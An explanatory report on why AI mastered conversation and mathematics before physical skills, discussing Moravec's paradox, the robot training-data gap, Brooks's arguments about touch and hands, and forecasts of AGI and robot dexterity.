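It is less clear whether reasoning needs a foundation of older abilities. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition, and that it could in theory learn this intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier. The mathematical results of 2026 show that a machine can reason at a very high level before it can move competently. But the models learned from people who had bodies, so they may have picked up some of the foundation second-hand, much as Harnad thinks they did with language.

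Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, came closest to the broad sample that Narayanan wants. He took more than 19,000 tasks from a US government database of what workers do. Three language models scored each task from 0 to 2 on four points: how much performers differ, how much data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and whether the brain has better methods for it. Management, technical and scientific jobs scored as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the hardest.

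Schaal built the scores from Erdil's theory, and nobody tested a machine on the tasks, so the results don't independently confirm the theory. Schaal acknowledges that the examples in his instructions may have influenced the models. Their training data probably also included discussions of Moravec's paradox. Online merchants were among the most exposed occupations, although Claude had lost money running a small shop a few months earlier.

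### Did the explanation predict the order?

Moravec made forecasts, so his view can be checked. In 1991 he expected robots to retrace the evolution of animals. Robots of 2000–2010 would have about the brainpower of a reptile and would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In the following decade they would learn from reward and punishment like small mammals, and in the 2020s they would simulate their surroundings and might be as smart as monkeys. He charted robots repeating evolution at about ten million times its original speed, covering 500 million years of it in 50.

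Moravec predicted that reasoning programs would meanwhile improve on their own and become superhuman by about 2030. Engineers would then combine them with the robots to make a machine with most human abilities. He was right about reasoning, and the proofs of 2026 came slightly ahead of his schedule, but he was much too optimistic about robots. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) observes that the most capable robot in a typical household is still a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs human help.

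His forecast for conversation was less accurate. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and memorising lay in the lowlands, which were already under water, and chess and theorem proving lay in the foothills. The high peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and "social interaction". He expected the water to cover the highest peaks in about another half century, and only then would machines converse as intelligently as any person on any subject. A five-minute Turing test is much easier than that, so he could say that machines have not reached that peak yet. But he had put conversation and physical skills at the same height, and language models now discuss almost any subject while robots still have trouble with laundry.

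Moravec also rejected the approach that later worked. In an exchange of comments about how machines might reach human intelligence (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he said that some of AI's founders had made "a giant mistake" in trying to skim off "the conscious surface of human thought". He wanted to use robots to build an unconscious foundation first. Language models learned mostly from human writing, which is close to that surface, although they also picked up patterns that the writers never noticed.

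Erdil instead grouped language with reasoning, among the skills that evolved recently and should therefore be easier for machines. He wrote this two years after the release of ChatGPT, so his account of conversation fits a result he already knew. His forecasts for mathematics and the manual trades were real predictions and have held up well, but someone who ignored evolution and looked only at where machines had the most data and the quickest feedback would have made much the same forecasts.

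Writers still disagree about how to classify conversation under Moravec's paradox. *NeuroAI and Beyond* groups language with games and mathematics, which people find demanding but AI has learned quickly. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* groups socialising with grasping objects, as tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers. Until this disagreement is settled, the paradox cannot be used to predict when AI should master conversation.

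Vision is a better test of whether evolutionary age explains the order in which machines gain abilities, because it is about as old as movement and has mattered just as much for survival. If age decided the order, machines should have learned to recognise objects long after they learned to chat. But the breakthrough in object recognition came around 2012, more than a decade before GPT-4.5 passed as human. Evolution may still help explain why machines struggle with the harder parts of seeing, as the visual mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest.

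## Is the gap a matter of data, feedback and hardware?

Developers could train language models on the trillions of words people had already written, but they have to create most of the data they use to train robots. People have left almost no record of how hard they grip a cup or how far they bend each finger around it. Among explanations that do not rest on evolution, this shortage of data has the most support as a cause of the gap between talk and physical work. Other proposed causes are robots' lack of touch, their clumsy hands, the consequences of physical mistakes, and a shortage of money and researchers.

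### The 100,000-year data gap

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that text is convenient for training because, when a model predicts the next words of a passage, the correct answer is already on the page, and one passage provides many such examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good text exist. A training example for a robot has to combine what its cameras recorded with what its motors did next, and no comparable public stock of such examples exists.

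Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*, estimated the size of the difference. Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, used standard conversions from words and images to time. Round numbers for text alone give about the same result:

1. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words.
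2. A person who read 230 words a minute without ever stopping would read about 121 million words a year.
3. Reading everything would therefore take about 93,000 years, or roughly 100,000.
4. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year.
5. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as there is text would take about 100,000 years.

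The last step is the weakest, because developers have since collected data faster than that rate. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a collection of 270,000 hours in November 2025. It was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, and each week's addition was larger than Goldberg's largest dataset. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that the chip company NVIDIA had a million hours a year later and released a tenth of them. Two other open collections, *Egocentric-100K* and the one that Paxton (2026) discusses in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, hold about 100,000 hours each.

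| Collection | Hours | Years without a break | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model, on Goldberg's estimate | 876 million | 100,000 | People, by writing and taking pictures |
| Largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 | Robots under remote control |
| Ambi Robotics' package sorters, over four years | about 193,000 | 22 | Robots at work |
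| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1 million | 114 | People wearing cameras and trackers |

By this measure, the gap shrank from 100,000-fold to about 900-fold in little more than a year, and it could shrink further. 조 (2026) reports in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* that one American supplier of robot training data wants a Korean company to analyse at least 7.3 million hours of video a year. If all of it were usable, that supplier alone would reach Goldberg's total in 120 years.

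The biggest collections of robot training data are recordings of people, so they contain no motor commands. An hour of handling objects isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, so nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of data, far more, or far less. Goldberg expects them to need more than language models did. Generalist has found that the quality and variety of recordings matter more than their volume, and claims that robotics is "no longer limited by data".

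### Teleoperation, simulation and robots at work

Teleoperation produces the most directly useful data, because the recorded movements are ones the robot can make, but it is slow. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg pointed out that eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data. Filling the whole gap this way would take about 438,000 people working 2,000 hours each. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $17.5 billion, not counting the cost of the robots. Potter adds that only a fraction of the recordings are useful, partly because operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

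There is good evidence that such recordings help. In the Robot Olympics, a model without earlier robot training completed none of the tasks. The choice of recordings also matters. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* reports that models trained first on its robot recordings did 30% better on average than models trained first on another open collection.

Simulation is much cheaper, and it works well for walking, flying and backflips. Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects because friction depends on surface details too small to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a grip that works in simulation can fail on a real glass. This may be changing. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using NVIDIA's simulation tools to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. However, NVIDIA has a commercial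 interest in these tools because it sells chips to their users, and success in simulation still has to carry over to real parts.

Goldberg's preferred remedy is to put robots to work before they are fully capable and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected its 22 years of data while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. To make robots reliable enough to sell, he recommends combining trained models with conventional engineering, such as software that calculates an arm's path from geometry. Data from working robots lacks variety, however, because a robot that sorts packages all day learns nothing about handling socks. Goldberg hopes that companies can move gradually into related skills, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them.

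### Learning from recordings of people

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, some of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. Flat video does not show exactly how the hands moved in three dimensions, so developers now pay people to wear cameras while they work. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a startup that recruits gig workers for this and has three leading AI companies as customers. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training.

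In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech tested whether a robot can learn something that only people have demonstrated. They started with π0.5, a model already trained on many kinds of robot recordings. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while doing four jobs. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted the path of the palm into the kind of movement a robot arm makes. The researchers trained one version of the model on robot recordings of similar jobs and another on an equal mix of robot and human recordings.

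| New situation, which only people had demonstrated | Human recordings | Score with robot recordings only | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into two cartons by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

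In the egg result, which is the easiest to interpret, the robot learned the idea of sorting from people. The robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, so 57% is close to what random placing would produce.

Kareer and colleagues also found that human recordings helped only when the model had already learned from varied robot data. With no earlier robot training, or with a quarter of the usual variety, human recordings brought no benefit. As variety increased, the model began to represent human and robot movements similarly, and the benefit appeared. The model learned where to move and what to do next from human recordings, but it learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone, because the researchers could not reliably estimate how open a person's hand was.

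Results from Generalist's later model, GEN-1, suggest that developers may not need robot recordings in the first stage of training. Generalist first trained it on half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost devices, then on about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. The previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%, and a version of GEN-0 trained without the first stage averaged 19%.

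The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence for the value of human recordings, because those two models differed only in whether they had the recordings. GEN-1 had less than twice as much data as GEN-0, but it also had better algorithms and practice on real robots, so data alone may not explain its 99%. Generalist chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

Results from other groups support a mixture of human and robot data. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model trained first on human video alone (50,000 hours) and then on robot data. It succeeded in 92% of attempts in tidy simulated scenes like those it had practised in, but in only 69% when the scenes varied. EgoScale, another project that reported gains from human video, needed matched recordings of people and robots doing the same things, according to EconoTimes. NVIDIA's latest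 robot model, GR00T 2, predicts future video and the robot's movements together, according to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026). This is meant to teach the model how objects behave as well as how hands move.

### Brooks on touch

Some roboticists think developers are collecting the wrong data. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands by watching video, however much they watch. He had in mind Tesla and the robotics company Figure, which had both announced plans to train humanoids this way.

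He argues that before machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers had already worked out how to capture what matters to people in each. Telephone companies knew which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras preserved the layout of a scene, and writing turned speech into symbols. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Training on video therefore leaves out information that human hands depend on, and he thinks no learning method can recover it.

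Brooks describes films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much hands depend on touch. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops a match and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

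The films are weaker evidence than Brooks suggests, because the woman did light the match. They show that losing the sense of touch in the fingertips makes a practised person slower and clumsier, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. Brooks also gave two readers different accounts of how much speed matters. He told one that humanoids have to match human dexterity "at the same speed as humans", and the other that he was arguing only about whether robots could learn the tasks, not about speed.

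Several readers offered counterexamples. One mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks replied that she cannot do some things other people can do with their hands, such as reaching into a bag and picking out the right object without looking. Another reader suggested that robots could make up for missing touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks did not object, because he was criticizing only the use of ordinary video as the sole training data.

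A third reader compared touch with symbol grounding. Language models became fluent without contact with the things words refer to, so perhaps enough video could make up for a lack of touch. But language models could learn from what people had written about their experience, whereas a video of a hand gripping an egg shows only traces of the force, such as a dent in the fingertip, and the hand often hides even those.

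Brooks himself had given a good reason to doubt the importance of fingertip sensors in his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*. He observed that a person using a cheap reach grabber, a stick with two plastic fingers, is more dexterous than any robot hand ever built. The grabber has no touch sensors at its tips, though its user can feel some force through the handle. If people can do so much with such a poor hand, robots in 2018 mostly lacked control.

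Results since September 2025 support that view for many jobs. Brooks cited Holson's 15 challenges as examples of the dexterity humanoids would need, and within three months robots without a sense of touch had done most of them. GEN-1 can pack a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds. But these results do not refute his narrower claim about video. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from teleoperation, and Kareer and colleagues had to use robot data to teach gripping. Generalist recorded people handling real objects while wearing its devices. The company attributes some of GEN-1's speed to these people being able to feel what they were doing, which most teleoperators cannot. A robot that learned only from video and could find keys in a full pocket would be much stronger evidence against Brooks.

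### Hands and bodies

Robot hands have changed little in decades. Brooks programmed arms with two flat sliding fingers in the 1970s, and his company was selling the same basic design forty years later. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. A two-fingered gripper limits what a robot can do and what it can learn, because two fingers cannot copy what a person does with five.

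Teleoperation can help separate poor hardware from poor control. If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough, and any failure when it works alone is a failure of control. Robots that fold laundry with occasional remote help have good enough hardware, because a human helper can usually finish the fold with the same grippers. The Olympic robot's gripper would not fit inside a shirt sleeve, which is a hardware problem that no amount of data would have fixed.

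Size is another problem for humanoids. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy to stay balanced. When it falls, its legs can hit someone with much of that energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Keeping that distance limits where humanoids can work, and so where they can gather experience around people.

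### Mistakes, retries and time

A mistake in conversation usually does little harm, and in a Turing test it can even help an AI pass as human. A physical mistake can make the task harder, because a robot that drops a glass then has to deal with the broken pieces.

A useful household robot might perform 500 actions a day, such as picking up a plate or opening a drawer. The table assumes that each action is equally likely to fail and that failures are independent.

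| Failure rate | Average failures a day | Chance of a day without failures | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 | practically zero | about 18,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.7% | about 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% | about 180 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | about 18 |

The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. With a failure rate of 1 in 10, the robot fails every few minutes, and its owner would be better off washing the dishes by hand. At 1 in 1,000, it fails about every other day, which would be fine if it dropped socks but not if it dropped a baby's bottle or left the gas on. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and customers accept this because a person can pick it up.

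Few published tests are long enough to establish failure rates as low as 1 in 1,000. Generalist reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. If none of those attempts failed, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 600. GEN-1's run of 86 T-shirts rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 29.

Learning from mistakes is also slower for robots. A language model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times at once, but a robot that attempted one task a minute would need nearly two years of nonstop work to make a million attempts, and somebody would have to put the objects back each time. Robots do learn this way, but from far fewer attempts. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a method for improving its models through their own experience, and GEN-1 became faster through practice than the people who had demonstrated its tasks.

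A robot also has to act in time. A person in a chat will wait several seconds for a reply, but a robot has to catch a sliding glass before it falls. Moving faster also makes control harder, because objects swing and slip more and camera images blur. Large general models are still far too slow to keep a legged robot upright, but specialised models have improved. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models.

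The harm errors can do and the need for speed cannot fully explain the gap, because both apply even more strongly to driving. A mistake at 100 km an hour can kill, and a car has little time to react. Yet driverless taxis were carrying the public years before GPT-4.5 passed as human. Unlike a robot doing housework, a car has to avoid touching things. It needs no fingers or sense of how soft an object is, and it has only a few controls. This suggests that contact with objects is a large part of what makes housework hard.

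### Money and researchers

Language may have come first because more people worked on it. According to the article *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, robotics has fewer researchers than the rest of AI, investors expect poor returns from it, and companies keep what they learn to themselves. Members of a robotics forum who discussed the article added that anyone can write software on a $2,000 laptop, while experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at perhaps $100,000.

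However, robotics has received decades of effort. Brooks notes that researchers have been trying to make robots handle objects for more than 65 years, and that a computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks in 1961. There was also a lot of money to be made by automating warehouse packing. Brooks wrote in 2018 that this had attracted a lot of research, but that the problem was still unsolved.

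Recent investment gives a better test of whether money was the obstacle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots, and The Robot Report has covered a $1.4 billion round for Skild AI, which builds models for many kinds of robot. Robots have improved quickly over the same period, but this would be expected whether the obstacle was money or data, because much of the money pays for recordings. Investors also tend to back a field once it starts to work, so some of the money may be a result of the progress.

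General language models complicate both explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96% of Apple's tabletop tasks without any demonstrations, and neither robotics funding nor a large collection of robot recordings accounts for that result. A company that worked mainly on language and code had partly solved a robotics problem, at least for simple tasks. Models trained on physical work are still faster and handle delicate contact better.

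### If robot data grows a hundredfold

A hundred times NVIDIA's million hours would be about 11,400 years of recordings, roughly a ninth of Goldberg's figure for text and images. Generalist's earlier experiments suggest a way to estimate the benefit, because the company found that a model's error in predicting the next movement follows the formula L(D) = (D_c/D)^α. Here D is the amount of data in the first stage of training, and D_c and α are constants for each kind of task. A hundredfold increase in D therefore multiplies the error by 100^(−α).

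The benefit of more data depends heavily on α. Suppose that a robot fails 1 time in 10 today and that failures fall in proportion to prediction error, which nobody has shown. A hundred times more data would then reduce the failure rate to about 1 in 16 if α is 0.1, 1 in 100 if it is 0.5, and 1 in 1,000 if it is 1. The model also has to be large enough to benefit. Generalist's models with a billion adjustable connections stopped improving as data increased, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve.

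The table shows what should happen if developers collect a hundred times more of the data they collect now, which is mostly video and hand tracking. One obstacle matters most.

| Main obstacle | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Robots become much more reliable at most jobs, including in new homes, with the hands they already have | Large models stop improving even though the new data are varied |
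| No sense of touch | Robots improve at jobs they can do by sight, but hardly at all at jobs done by feel | A robot without touch sensors learns to find keys in a pocket |
| Poor hands | Robots approach what a person can do with the same robot by remote control, then stop improving | Robots master jobs that no remote operator can do with those hands |
| Costly mistakes and slow reactions | Robots improve in tests, but stay in jobs where errors are cheap or a person can step in | Robots spread to fragile and dangerous work while they still fail often |
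| Too little money and too few researchers | Progress follows total spending, including spending on hands and sensors, more closely than it follows hours of data | Progress stays slow after years of heavy investment |
| Evolution's long head start, as Erdil argues | Robots improve, but still need far more experience than a child to learn physical skills | Robots reach human dexterity with about as much experience as a child |

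More than one of these explanations could be true. The data and evolutionary explanations are especially easy to confuse because both allow robots to improve with more data, but they differ over why robots need so much. GEN-1 learned from more than 20 times as many hours of physical activity as a five-year-old, who has been awake for roughly 22,000 hours and can already dress and eat without help. The difference could mean that brains learn movement more efficiently, as Erdil believes, or that the child had better experience. This comparison can't separate the two, because the child spent those hours acting, feeling the results and trying again, while GEN-1 trained mostly on recordings of people.

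Developers could test how much touch matters without waiting for a hundredfold increase. They could use touch sensors to record people doing the same jobs, train one model on the full recordings and another on the recordings without the touch data, and compare the two on jobs done by feel. Brooks describes a device from MIT that could supply such recordings. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own, and sensors in the robot hand's fingers and palm record what it touches as the two hands move together.

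## What do forecasters expect about the remaining gap?

Few forecasters have published a date for a robot that matches an ordinary person at physical work in unfamiliar places. Most give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they disagree about whether an AGI must be able to control a robot. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, using a definition that includes this ability, gave a median date of November 2030. A panel of experts whose definition left it out gave a later date, 2050, because they set a much higher standard for mental work.

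### Two kinds of general AI

Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and "general AI". The weaker kind doesn't require a robot, but one system must pass a typed Turing test of the sort that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award, score 90% on a common-sense reading test, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Erich Grunewald pointed out that people answering the question are forecasting those particular conditions, not weak AGI in general.

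Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the other question on a play-money prediction market, lists four conditions for general AI:

1. The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test.
2. With a suitable robot body and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
3. It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam questions known as MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject.
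4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

A single system must do all of this, and it should be able to report its progress while it builds the car. Developers can settle the question without a demonstration if they credibly state that their system meets the conditions.

Building the car requires much less than embodied competence. The robot can work at a bench, from a kit with instructions, and only has to succeed once. The job would still be hard for 2026 robots because it consists mostly of fitting small parts together.

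The medians have moved a lot. The October 2025 values come from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), and the later ones come from lists of questions that Metaculus published in the first half of 2026 and in July.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 6 years 2 months |
| First half of 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
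| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

About 1,800 people had answered the first question by July 2026, and about 1,900 the second. Their combined forecast for general AI was far from certain, with its middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036. These forecasts predate autumn 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and other language models controlled robot arms much better than earlier models had.

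Earlier forecasts moved even more. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median forecast for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The question was still open in July 2026. For general AI, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. That median moved later by three and a half years by October 2025, then earlier by almost three years by July 2026.

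### Why the difference does not measure the robot lag

The general question includes a harder Turing test and harder academic tests as well as the robot task, and a system could meet any of these conditions last. The last column of the table therefore doesn't isolate the time robots need to catch up with conversation. For example, a robot might build the Ferrari in 2028, but the general question would remain open if nobody had organised a two-hour conversation test.

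Errors in the exam questions could also cause a delay. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports errors in 57% of the virology questions checked. A system that knew virology perfectly could score below 75% in that subject because of errors in the answer key.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the definition too strict because it includes robotics, which is lagging. If robotics is the slowest part, the November 2030 forecast is mainly about the model car. September 2027 would still be a poor starting point for measuring the lag behind conversation, because the weaker question also includes an Atari game and an exam.

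The difference between two medians can also be misleading in itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks that three futures are equally likely:

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2028 and 2036, eight years apart. Yet the forecaster thinks the wait will probably be one year.

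Metaculus forecasters have also predicted the wait directly. In October 2025, their median forecast in *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) was 1.3 years between a pass of the Loebner silver type and AGI. That is far below the six years in the table for the same month. However, only 41 people had answered, and some of their forecasts may have been years old. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long robots will take.

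### Odds on the long conversation tests

In October 2025, 175 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 10 May 2029 for AI passing a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. The median date for general AI was more than four years later. Both questions include a hard conversation test, so the gap between the two dates is closer to a forecast about robots, but the general AI question's academic conditions and the different groups of forecasters still make the comparison imperfect.

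In the same month, 525 forecasters answering Barnett's question gave an 85% chance that a computer would win Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. A median of May 2029 for the long test implies only a little more than a 50% chance by the end of that year, so the two forecasts look inconsistent. One possible reason is that the Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, will arrange the test and decide the winner, according to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The other question depends on somebody choosing to run a long and expensive test, and developers have little to gain from a chatbot that convincingly denies being a chatbot.

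Traders on Manifold were less confident about the bet. In 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed two markets on it, at 52% and 55%. Manifold also had a market on the "coffee test", which is much closer to embodied competence than the model car task. In this test, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. The market gave a 39% chance of a pass before 2029. The bet's deadline is a year later, so these traders did not expect robots to be far behind the hardest conversation test. But a robot that passed once might still fail in another kitchen.

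### AGI without a robot

Some forecasters have used conversation alone as their standard. Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. To pass, the system had to be rated more human than at least a third of the human participants by at least half the judges. Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. An AI could therefore do most practical work at a computer before it met this definition.

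By 2026 many forecasters were measuring AI progress by work rather than conversation. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares well-known researchers' forecasts of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Every researcher who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasts don't cover physical work such as plumbing.

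The 2050 forecast comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and successful forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on how to grade AI predictions, describes the panel's survey of April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a system had to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

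LEAP's date is about 20 years after the Metaculus date, although only Metaculus requires a robot. The LEAP panel may be more cautious, but its definition is also far more demanding, because matching top experts across nearly all mental work is harder than passing a few tests, even when one involves building a toy car. Comparing AGI dates without comparing the definitions can easily make a difference in standards look like a disagreement about progress.

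### What researchers expected in 2016

In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do specific physical and verbal tasks, such as folding laundry and writing essays. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The table shows when the researchers expected AI to have a 50% chance of being able to do some of these tasks.

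| Task | Years from 2016 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 5.6 | Not met, though robots fold customers' laundry with remote help |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 8 | Met |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | Not shown |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 9.6 | Met by 2023 |
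| Drive a truck | 11 | Partly met, on chosen highways |
| Work as a surgeon | 37 | Not met |
| Produce mathematics fit for a top journal | 43.4 | Largely met, more than 30 years early |

The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a computer could write a good school essay. The essay came first, and by the end of 2026 the laundry forecast had been wrong for several years. They also expected surgery about six years before mathematical research. That order was also wrong, although the mathematics task included choosing which theorems to prove, whereas people chose famous problems such as the local smoothing conjecture.

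The forecasters expected AI to do easy-looking tasks early, whether verbal or physical, and work that takes people years of training late. Their forecasts do not show a general belief that AI would master conversation before physical work. They were too pessimistic about essays and mathematics, and too optimistic about laundry.

An earlier demonstration may have encouraged their optimism. In 2010 a robot at UC Berkeley folded 50 out of 50 previously unseen towels, taking about 25 minutes for each. A robot would need more than speed to match a shop employee, who also folds shirts, trousers and clothes that arrive inside out, but that would have been easy to overlook in 2016.

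A later AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend, and a single date from such a survey deserves little trust. Perhaps people think of surgeons and electricians when they read "occupation", and of computer work when they read "task".

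### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from video, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every January since. Many have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so only an early success can prove them wrong.

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | 2023 |
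| The same kind of agent in public use | 2025 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter | 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 |
| Dexterous robot hands that are generally available | 2030 |
| An affordable version of the home robot | 2035 |

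Brooks therefore expected AI to hold conversations before robots had useful hands. He wrote this nearly five years before ChatGPT, and the order has held. The home robot is the closest case so far. Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying unfamiliar homes in April 2025, but they moved on wheels and could not climb steps.

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks added predictions for the next ten years. He expects the hands of deployed robots to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new kinds of mechanical design.

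He reasons that we can learn little from a demonstration about when a product will work for ordinary customers. Engineers still have to deal with rare failures, worn parts, safety and cost, which takes years even when nobody doubts the basic idea. Waymo's slow progress from road tests to a public service supports this view. However, cautious dates are also safer for the forecaster, since predicting "no earlier than 2100" for every item would earn a perfect score for decades.

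### Could AI research close the gap?

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect robots to improve quickly once AI can do AI research. In their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems take over research at a leading company, become much better at it than people, and then design robots and direct the factories that build them. The group now also forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which could do an AI laboratory's programming in place of its staff. In April 2026, according to Lee, Kokotajlo expected it to arrive in 2028.

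The case for a fast catch-up has four main steps:

1. AI that can write code and run experiments will speed up the development of better AI, including the models that control robots.
2. Many robot bodies are already better than the software that controls them, since people can do useful work with the same bodies by remote control. Better software would therefore help at once.
3. Large numbers of AI researchers could then improve simulations, sensors and hands.
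4. Car makers already produce tens of millions of complicated machines a year, and could convert factories to make robots, much as they converted them to make aircraft in the Second World War.

Apple's tests support the second step, because replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 while keeping the same robot more than doubled the success rate on simulated tasks.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a possible stage before capable robots in which AI directs human workers. By telling each worker what to do next, AI could enable inexperienced people to do skilled physical work, which would let it expand factories before robots had good hands. If the workers wore cameras and touch sensors, this stage might also produce the recordings needed to train robots.

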